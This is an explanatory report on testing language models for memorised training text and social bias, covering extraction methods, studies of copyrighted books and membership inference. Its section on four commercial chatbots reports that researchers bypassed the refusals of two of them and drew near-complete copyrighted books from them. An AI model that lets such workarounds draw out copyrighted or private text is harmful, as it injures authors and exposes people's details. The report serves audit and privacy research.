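# Auditing language models for memorisation and bias after release, compared with building safeguards in

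## What memorisation, social bias and audits are

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models write by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. As a result, a model can reproduce passages of its training text, including people's contact details and parts of copyrighted books. It can also describe or treat people differently according to their race, gender or other group. Outsiders often find these faults by testing a model that is already in use. Developers can try to prevent them earlier, through the data they choose, the way they train the model, or the software they put around it. Neither approach can replace the other, and some tests after release only work if the developer prepared for them before training began.

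### From collected text to a released model

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. Yeong's *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models* gives the example of "pseudonymisation", which may become "pseudonym" and "isation". The model is a network of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might follow. A separate rule then picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. If the rule always picks the most probable token, the same prompt (the text a user enters) should give the same answer each time. Most products pick tokens at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary even though the weights stay fixed.

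Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the collected text. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on further data for particular tasks, and alignment, which pushes the model towards human preferences and the developer's usage policies. Alignment makes ChatGPT behave like a conversational assistant.

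*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) places these steps in a longer supply chain. People write things, someone digitises them, and someone else collects and curates the results into a training set. Pretraining and fine-tuning come next. The developer then either publishes the weights or puts the model inside a service, and users generate text with it. Alignment can happen before or after release, and later stages can feed back into earlier ones. Different organisations may run different stages, so a dataset curator's decision can affect what another organisation's chatbot produces much later.

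Besides the model, a service may include filters that block some prompts or check outputs before the user sees them. A filter can hide a fault that remains in the model's weights.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Memorisation is the encoding of a specific piece of training data in a model's weights, so that a near-exact copy can be recovered. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition also requires the copy to cover a substantial portion of the piece, and it allows any means of recovery, including ones not yet invented. Memorisation happens during training, and extraction happens afterwards, when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is their wider term for any output of this kind, whatever the user intended, and it is most useful for copying that the user did not seek. For example, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini,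 Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that at least one of the 1,000 GPT-3 text samples OpenAI had published contained a memorised training example, with no attacker involved.

Most of what a model learns is not memorisation in this sense. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the difference with image generators. A user asked one for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England, and it combined general patterns to produce a recognisable Vader in a scene that no training picture contained. Researchers gave another generator only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", and it produced a slightly grainy copy of one training photograph. There are endless possible pictures of a person, so a match that close has to come from the weights.

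Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorisation of text in terms of probabilities. A sentence usually has many plausible continuations, but for a memorised passage the model puts so much probability on one that the others are very unlikely. When Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and took the most probable token at each step, the model produced verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel.

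This should not be too surprising, because training rewards the model for giving high probability to its training text. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model would do this perfectly if it memorised what follows every opening in the data. Models memorise far less than this because the data are so large.

An objection is that clever prompting can produce anything. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick, measured precisely enough and translated into English, also contains the *New York Times*. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply with a toy model that simply repeats its prompt. It can "generate" any article, but all the information comes from the user. The newspaper's evidence against OpenAI looked different: the prompt held the opening of an article, and GPT-4 supplied hundreds of further words that were almost identical to the original. That seems a good answer, and it gives a practical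 test of what counts. The copied text has to go well beyond what the prompt already supplied. (Whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy in law is a separate matter, on which courts have disagreed.)

Researchers have no general way yet to read memorised passages directly from a model's weights, so they mostly infer memorisation from outputs. Extracting a passage shows that it was in the model, but an attempt may fail only because the prompt was too short, the tester tried too few times, or a filter blocked the output.

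### Social bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people according to their social group. It has two main forms. The first is harmful portrayal, such as when a model asked for stories about hospitals keeps making the doctors men and the nurses women. This stereotypes the sexes even if no decision depends on the stories. The second is unequal allocation, where a model's output affects who gets a job, a loan or medical care. For example, a recruiter's model might rank the same CV lower when the name suggests a Black applicant. The two forms can occur separately, so a model's stories are only weak evidence of how it would rank CVs.

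A single long output that matches a training document can prove that the model memorised it, but a single rejected applicant proves very little about bias. Bias is a difference between cases, so an auditor has to construct cases to compare. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) does this with sentences that already contain the correct answer, changing only the name. One sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any shift in the model's answer comes from the name. The names belong to countries, companies and politicians, so this tests favouritism in general rather than social bias, but the same reasoning applies to people's names.

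They also stress that a model's bias depends on the social setting and on choices made by whoever measures it. Auditors testing for memorisation must also decide how closely an output has to match the original to count as a near-exact copy, but they at least have an original to compare it with. For bias, they have to specify what equal treatment would have looked like.

### Audits, safeguards and access

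A retrospective audit is a structured test of a model after its release. A built-in safeguard is a measure the developer takes before release, in the data, the training or the system, to prevent or limit a fault. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, though some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to the words. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

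An audit produces evidence but leaves the model unchanged until someone acts on the result. If an auditor finds a hundred memorised phone numbers, the model still contains them after the audit. A safeguard changes the model or the system around it, but does not by itself show that the change was enough. A developer who removes every duplicate document before training may still not know how much the model memorised.

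### An early audit: GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues published an audit of this kind at a security conference in 2021, testing GPT-2, which OpenAI had already made public. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit, after removing duplicate documents.

The usual warning sign of memorisation is overfitting, when a model predicts its training text much better than text it has never seen. GPT-2 barely overfitted. Its average error was only about 10 per cent lower on training text than on unseen text, so many people at the time assumed that a model like this would leak little. The researchers looked for exceptions that the average could hide.

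They had black-box access to GPT-2, including its output probabilities. They had it write 200,000 samples by each of three methods: starting from nothing, starting with extra randomness to get more variety, and starting from a few words of web text. Then they had to guess which of the 600,000 samples were copied from the training data. The obvious clue is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A memorised text should score close to 1. Perplexity alone worked poorly because GPT-2 also gave high probability to repetition, such as "I love you" over and over.

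The researchers got a better clue by comparing GPT-2 with a second measure, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. They looked for samples that GPT-2 predicted well but that the second measure rated as difficult. Compression software can easily shorten repetitive text, but it has no stored information about a stranger's fax number. If GPT-2 predicts that number with confidence and zlib can't shorten it, the number was probably in GPT-2's training data.

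The team combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for all 1,800 by hand, and OpenAI checked them against the training set, which it had never released. These checks identified 604 distinct memorised examples. In the best combination, 67 of the 100 candidates were memorised, compared with 9 when samples generated without a prompt were ranked by perplexity alone. Much of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and licence texts, but 32 examples contained contact details, and half of those belonged to private individuals. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one document in the training set.

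GPT-2 gave out private individuals' details word for word, so a common explanation of memorisation isn't very reassuring to them. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, argues that models do not store records as a database does, and that they reproduce personal details, usually in paraphrase, mainly when these occur very often in the training text. The point about databases is fair, and Lemley and Cooper make it too.

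The figure of 604 is a lower bound on what GPT-2 had memorised, because it covers only 1,800 candidates from one set of samples. The count also depended on OpenAI's help, because a web search can show that a text is online but not that it was in the training set. The audit did not fix GPT-2, whose weights anyone could already download.

### Why both faults tend to surface late

One reason, which GPT-2 already illustrates, is that the checks developers routinely run during training measure averages. A good average can hide memorisation of rare passages or poor treatment of a small group.

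Outsiders seldom know what data a model was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not fully comparable because the questions and the list of companies had changed, but most of the companies scored in both years did worse. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Without that data, outsiders can't check suspected memorisation against the original or look for the source of a suspected bias. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) notes that training data is often a driving cause of bias.

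Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act produce confidential documents, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains, but since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no such summary, while several small open-source teams had produced good ones. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even if every developer complied, people could rarely tell from a summary whether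 a particular page was in the dataset. Orr also argues that these summaries don't reveal the practices and reasoning behind a dataset.

A general-purpose model is also hard to test because it has no fixed list of uses. Yeong describes a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^51 different ten-token prompts. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Some memorised passages come out only after a long, specific prompt, and a developer who doesn't suspect that the model memorised a passage has little reason to write that prompt. Similarly, a model that passes a fixed set of test sentences for bias may behave differently when a bank uses it to summarise loan files, and the developer may not know that any bank does so.

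The people with the most reason to check a model for memorisation or bias are the last who can do so. The *New York Times* could easily recognise copies of its own articles, but it could only test OpenAI's models once they were available to use. It sued in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch. The person whose name, address and phone number GPT-2 reproduced learned of it from the researchers, after the model was already public. A job applicant rejected by a biased model may never find out about the bias, because applicants see only the decision they received, not the one the same CV would have received under another name.

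## Measuring memorisation by making a model reproduce text

Carlini and colleagues did not know in advance which passages GPT-2 had memorised. An auditor who already has the text, such as a newspaper with its own articles, can test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning and checking whether it produces the rest. Most measurements of memorisation work this way. The results depend heavily on how many tries the model gets and how closely its output must match the original to count as memorised.

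### The prefix and suffix test

The standard test starts with 100 tokens of text from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and has it generate 50 more by always picking the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 generated tokens match the real second half, called the suffix. Running the test on thousands of passages gives an extraction rate, which is the share of passages extracted.

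Fifty tokens are about 38 English words. The test takes few resources to run, and Google and Meta have used it in the reports that accompany new models. But the tester needs real training text, so researchers mostly run it on models whose training data is at least partly known. It is also better suited to models that continue a text than to chatbots, which tend to reply to a prompt instead of finishing it.

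Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage that the standard test misses. They gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, a prefix from its training data. The first 36 tokens of its continuation were correct. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different one, and the rest of the text diverged from the original. If that token had been correct, every later token would have been too. The standard test counts this as a failure to reproduce the passage, but with the random sampling that most products use, the model would reproduce it exactly about once in six tries.

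### Counting many tries

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability instead of a yes or no. The model computes a probability for each token of the true suffix, given everything before it. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives p, the chance that a single try reproduces the whole suffix. Finding p doesn't require generating any text, because running the true passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities.

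If one try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the passage appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The researchers checked this by having a model write 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the formula matched what they saw.

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, p is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so most tries succeed. At 0.90 per token, p is only about 0.005, or roughly one in 200, but someone who tries 100 times still has about a 40% chance of seeing the passage at least once. At 0.50 per token, p falls below one in a quadrillion, and no realistic number of tries is likely to produce the passage.

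Repeated tries matter most for private data. A person looking for a card number can often check each result elsewhere, so one success in a hundred tries may do harm.

Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a model reproduces a passage. In the 0.90 example the correct token is always the most probable one, so the standard test would extract the passage every time, while an ordinary user would see it about once in 200 tries. Hayes and colleagues found both kinds of error when they tested models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the models' training data. For the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, the standard test gave an extraction rate of 1.3%. With no limit on the number of tries, the rate rose to about 9%. But when they counted only passages with at least an even chance of appearing within a given number of tries, sampling needed more than 17 tries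 to match the standard test.

The choice of test changed which of two similarly sized models looked worse. Pythia 1B leaked more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the standard test, but less under the probabilistic test.

Researchers still have to choose the smallest p that counts as extraction. A common cut-off is 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. To reach it, a 50-token suffix needs an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

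### Copies that are almost exact

An exact-match test rejects a copy with one misplaced space. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that failed the test even though a near-exact copy differed only in the spacing around a dash. Llama 2 70B would have produced a copy that close more than three times in four.

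They count a continuation as near-exact if at most five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) turn it into the original. Adding up the probabilities of all such continuations is hard. Even with only two substitutions allowed, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants, and estimating a small probability by sampling can take about 100,000 tries per passage. Their method instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The total is a lower bound, because the search may drop some near-exact copies.

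They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. The standard test extracted 0.61% of them. Allowing small edits alone raised this to 1.62%, and using probabilities alone, still with exact matching, raised it to 1.42%. Making both changes raised it to 2.57%, about four times the standard result. The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended, so the increase was not simply due to chance matches. Exact matching also understated memorisation more in larger models.

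Lemley and Cooper note that many of the attempts to extract a passage that earlier experiments counted as failures had produced near-verbatim copies of it.

### Two hundred books in open-weight models

An extraction rate for a whole dataset doesn't show an author how much of one particular book a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, set out to measure this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others had used for training. The team drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including very popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

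For each book, the researchers took a 100-token window at the start and moved it forward ten characters at a time until the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 windows. For each window, they computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50 (the suffix). They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix above a chosen probability. They used heavily overlapping windows because outsiders don't know how the developer split the book for training, and a model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

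As far as this test could detect, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but some had memorised much of certain books. With the cut-off at 0.1%, coverage of the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was about 96%. Counting only suffixes that the model produces at least half the time, coverage was still 43%. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model.

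Coverage of the same book also varied widely between models. At a cut-off of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91% in Llama 3.1 70B, 25% in the older Llama 1 65B, and 0.4% in Pythia 12B, although all three had trained on Books3. Size explains part of this, since larger models generally memorise more, but models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The team suspected that popular books are more likely to be memorised because so many copies and quotations circulate online, and also pointed to the developers' training choices. Nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

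An average hides these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, yet its extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%. If all 200,000 books in the dataset were equally long and a model memorised one of them completely and nothing else, the extraction rate would be 0.0005%, and a tester who drew 10,000 random passages would most likely draw none from that book. A low average therefore does not rule out memorisation of a particular author's book, and extensive memorisation of Harry Potter is almost no evidence about an obscure novel in the same dataset.

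Longer prompts can also draw out more memorised text. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. However, coverage began to level off, and some stretches of other books never appeared no matter how much of the preceding text the model received.

A model that can reproduce short passages of a book may not be able to produce the whole book in one go. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B could, the researchers gave it the first six tokens of Harry Potter, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output, using a search for highly probable text. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and when it did, they inserted the next chapter heading. It produced a near-perfect copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is identical. The researchers describe this as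 an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Four commercial chatbots

With an open-weight model, a tester can see the probability the model gives each token and choose how tokens are picked. The companies behind commercial chatbots usually allow neither. They also train their models to refuse some requests and add filters to the service. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined whether they could still get such models to reproduce long passages of books. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

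The researchers gave each model a sentence or two from the beginning of a book and asked for the continuation. If the answer was roughly right, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers bypassed those refusals.

They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in the right order and in long, closely matching blocks. Software first finds runs of identical words, joins runs separated by up to two words, and drops any block shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks separated by up to ten words and drops any shorter than 100. Words in the gaps do not count, and repeated passages count once. The score is conservative. It can miss copying that is broken up or out of order, but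 a chance resemblance is very unlikely to run to 100 words.

The team did not know for certain what the four companies had trained on. They rely on the length of these blocks, and on the fact that the books had long been in datasets commonly used for training. For the first Harry Potter book, single runs gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching block | Refused at first |
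|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

A low percentage can still mean a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. Grok 3 scored 1.3% on *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words.

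Harry Potter was one of the most successful cases. The team tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, and in most experiments recall was at most 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost in full: Harry Potter, *1984*, and the public-domain *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, and for a novel published in July 2025. The second novel was too recent to be in the models' training data, so it served as a check on the method.

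Sometimes a model imitated a book instead of copying its text. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and a similar scene in different words, and its recall score for that book was exactly zero. The score measures copied text and ignores borrowed plots and characters, which may still matter to an author.

Ahmed and colleagues are cautious about these results. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the sample is weak evidence about books in general. They also adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as they could, and mostly report the best single run, so readers can't use the table to rank the four models by how much they memorise or how well they resist extraction. Cost limited the experiments too. Recovering Harry Potter cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other researchers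 may not be able to repeat the tests, because companies change their services. By late November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat interface.

The researchers also call their results a loose lower bound on memorisation. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but they recovered more text when they started again from the opening of each later chapter. Its low score in the table therefore partly reflects where the refusals began.

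### When a match shows memorisation

The obvious worry about all these experiments is that a good model might sometimes produce the right words because they are easy to predict.

Two reports from 2026 on newer models show that this happens. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the developers' own report on the multilingual model of that name, includes a memorisation test on the last part of the model's training data. The developers scored how much the model's continuations overlapped with the originals and looked at the documents with the highest scores. Some were short texts where the model had written about the same topic in similar words without copying. Mathematical documents scored highly because they are formulaic. In English and French web pages, the model copied boilerplate such as HTML headers verbatim, but the rest of its text diverged from the original.

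Computer code is even more predictable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of the Python functions in one training set almost exactly. A reference model, used to show how many would match anyway, did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were matched by OLMo-3-32B but not by the reference model. Without the comparison, a reader might have taken the whole 1.6% for memorisation.

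*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. The test applies the same procedure to suspected training text and to similar text that the model can't have seen. The second set gives the null distribution, the range of results expected without memorisation. A passage counts as memorised only if its probability is high compared with that range.

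The tester counts the unseen passages that score at least as high as the suspect one, adds one, and divides by the number of unseen passages plus one. If 49 out of 4,999 unseen passages score that high, the result is 50 divided by 5,000, or 1%. A tester who flags passages as memorised when the result is 1% or lower will wrongly flag about one unmemorised passage in a hundred, or about 100 in 10,000.

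One experiment tested how much the length of a match matters, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With the standard test shortened to a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Predictable text would therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from one match, a passage that turned out to be in the training data.

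The same comparison exposes prompts that give the answer away, since a chatbot told to repeat a passage copies training text and new text equally well. A less obvious example is a technique that searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. It made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training. The technique therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky quotation, although it may well have.

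Some researchers go further and conclude that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text word for word without having trained on it. Cooper and colleagues answer that such experiments often overlook near-copies in the training data. The controls in the study of 200 books support Cooper and colleagues. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, appeared to have memorised four small parts of one book, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. In four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations came close to the 0.1% cut-off.

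A long exact match is strong evidence that the model memorised the text, if the text is distinctive and the prompt did not supply it. It also shows that the text or a near-copy was in the training data, but it does not show which source the text came from. For example, a model that reproduces a famous line from a novel may have learned it from a quotations website.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

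A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one, as the results for *Beloved* and GPT-4.1 show. Under Cooper and colleagues' stricter rule, a passage that fails their test supports no claim either way, because the model may still have memorised it in a form the test does not extract.

If a tester measures a suffix's probability after a certain prefix as 10^-21, a user who types that prefix and samples the answer will practically never see the suffix. At a thousand tries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. But this result applies only to that prefix and that way of picking tokens, and the passage may still be stored in the weights.

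Cooper and colleagues estimated how large this hidden part can be by pairing older books with recent ones by the same author. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with a later book in the series that came out after Llama 3.1's training. They removed quotations of older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe, from the recent book and took the highest remaining score as the limit of what prediction alone could achieve. For Llama 3.1 70B, these limits were between 10^-27 and 10^-21. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book exactly within 100,000 tries, or 18.7% if small edits are allowed.

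The 68.5% figure relies on a single comparison book, so its error rate is unknown. But raising the threshold 100,000-fold only lowers the figure to 55.6%, and the gap between what the model has memorised and what sampling can extract remains large. Anyone who has the weights can also search directly for the most probable continuations. Cooper and colleagues used this method to recover near-exact copies that ordinary sampling would have needed many more tries to find.

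## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test for whether a model was trained on a particular text. It is useful when nobody can get the model to reproduce any of the text, since the model may still have been trained on it. A novelist may want to test for their book, and a researcher may want to test for benchmark questions they suspect were in the training data. Training on a text usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it, and the test looks for that improvement. Researchers call the texts in the training data members and all other texts non-members.

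### Score, threshold and error rates

The tester gives the text a score, usually its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a text with a perplexity of 4 has a loss of about 1.39. If the loss is below a threshold, the tester flags the text as a member of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A lower threshold usually reduces both rates.

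Researchers often summarise a test with one number, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

Plain loss has the same weakness as perplexity in the GPT-2 audit, because simple text gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares plain loss with four scores meant to correct for this. Two resemble the clues from the GPT-2 audit. One subtracts the loss that a second "reference" model gives the text, and the other divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression. A third averages over only the least probable tokens, since a text from the training data should contain fewer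 tokens to which the model gives a very low probability. The fourth checks whether the model predicts the text better than slightly altered copies of it.

They ran all five on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose makers had set part of it aside, so the researchers knew which texts were members and could draw non-members from the same sources. The tests did little better than chance. On Wikipedia articles, the AUCs for the largest model ran from 0.516 to 0.579, and no test reached 0.6 on any source except computer code from GitHub.

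One likely reason is that Pythia's developers, like most, went through their very large dataset only about once, so any single text had little effect on the model. Another is that texts overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did about three quarters of those in unseen code. It isn't obvious that such texts should count as unseen. When the researchers replaced a single random token in a training text, the tests became less likely to flag it than an unseen text, though so small a change would hardly matter to someone worried about a leak.

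### The comparison texts

Other researchers had reported much better results, including AUCs of 0.74 on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia excerpts, and 0.88 on BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts. The main objection is that these results may reflect the age of the texts rather than whether the model trained on them. To estimate a false positive rate, a tester needs texts that could have been in the training set but were not. Duan and colleagues had such texts because the Pile's makers had set some aside. Someone testing a commercial model doesn't know what is in the training set, so they usually use texts published after the training data ended. These newer texts mention different events and differ in style, so a score may separate them from older texts even if the model trained on neither.

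Duan and colleagues showed that changing only the comparison texts can greatly affect a test's score. When they replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles from the Pile with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of the reference-model test on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

In *SoK*, a survey of these tests, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell supposed members from non-members by counting words, without using a language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, higher than the tests that used a language model. On WikiMIA the most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", because the newer excerpts treated contractions differently. One team had matched its old and new books by original publication date, but the classifier still separated them almost perfectly,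 mainly because Project Gutenberg, which hosts them, had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. On the Pile's own random split, as expected, the classifier did no better than chance.

A high AUC from the word counter doesn't prove that a membership test used the same clues. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked this directly in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They applied the test based on the least probable tokens to two sets of Wikipedia text, one older and one newer, neither of which was in Pythia's training data. The test still labelled the older set as members, with an AUC of about 0.7.

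Much of these tests' apparent success disappears when texts from inside and outside the training data are carefully matched. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, compares texts that were in OLMo 2's training data with texts that were not, matched for similar wording and, where possible, date and quality. The best of 18 tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42. Even the 0.68 may overstate how well the tests work, since the matching did not cover how hard the texts were to predict in the first place.

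Dates matter much less in extraction tests than in membership tests, because long exact matches with unseen text are rare whatever the text's age. Membership scores for seen and unseen text overlap so heavily that a small difference in style can outweigh the effect of training.

### Why matching may not be enough for an accusation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can prove that a company trained a commercial model on it. A judge would need to know the test's false positive rate, which is how often it would still give a positive result if the company had left out this one text and otherwise trained the model as before. To measure that rate, the accuser would have to sample the null distribution by retraining the model many times without the text, which would take the company's data and methods and a great deal of money.

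Testing one finished model on many other texts does not measure the false positive rate for a particular text. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme hypothetical example in which half of all models trained without a certain text would predict it well anyway, while every such model predicts the comparison texts badly. The true false positive rate for that text is 50%, but the comparison texts give an estimate of zero.

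A tester can shrink the difference in age by comparing texts from just before and just after the end of the training data. Researchers have done this with scientific papers published a month on either side, and a simple classifier could not tell the two groups apart. However, the comparison does not test texts published years earlier, which are the most likely to have spread across the web and left a trace in the model. It can also fail without anyone noticing. If the company last collected papers a year before the stated end date, the training data contains none of the "before" group, so the test finds nothing even if the company used thousands of older papers.

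Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One is extracting a long, distinctive passage from the model. The others require the owner to act before publication, for example by hiding a watermark or a random string (a canary) in the text.

Their argument seems right for models whose training data is secret. It is weaker when the developer has published the data and training recipe, because researchers can then train a comparison model, at least for small models.

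### What a flag is worth

An error in the false positive rate can greatly change what a result means. Suppose a tester has 2,000 texts, half of them members, and a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 10 of the 1,000 non-members, so a flagged text has a 50/60 chance, or about 83%, of being a member.

Suppose the 1% false positive rate was measured on newer texts, and the real rate for non-members of the same age as the suspect texts is 4%. The test then flags 40 non-members instead of 10, and the probability that a flagged text was in the training data falls to 50/90, or about 56%. It was 50% before the test, so the flag adds very little. The tester would not notice the problem, because the flagged texts look the same in both cases.

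The reliability of a flag also depends on how common members are. If only one text in a hundred is a member, the original test, with its real false positive rate of 1%, flags about 5 members and 99 non-members in every 10,000 texts. A flagged text is then a member only about 5% of the time. Even before testing, a book in a dataset the company is known to have used is much more likely to be a member than a random web page.

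### Tests that use reference models

The tests may do badly because they are crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running one of the strongest known tests, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so about half of them have trained on any given text. Their losses on that text form two ranges, one from the models that trained on it and one from those that did not. The tester then checks which range better fits the text's loss under the model being tested. LiRA in effect builds the null distribution that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't get.

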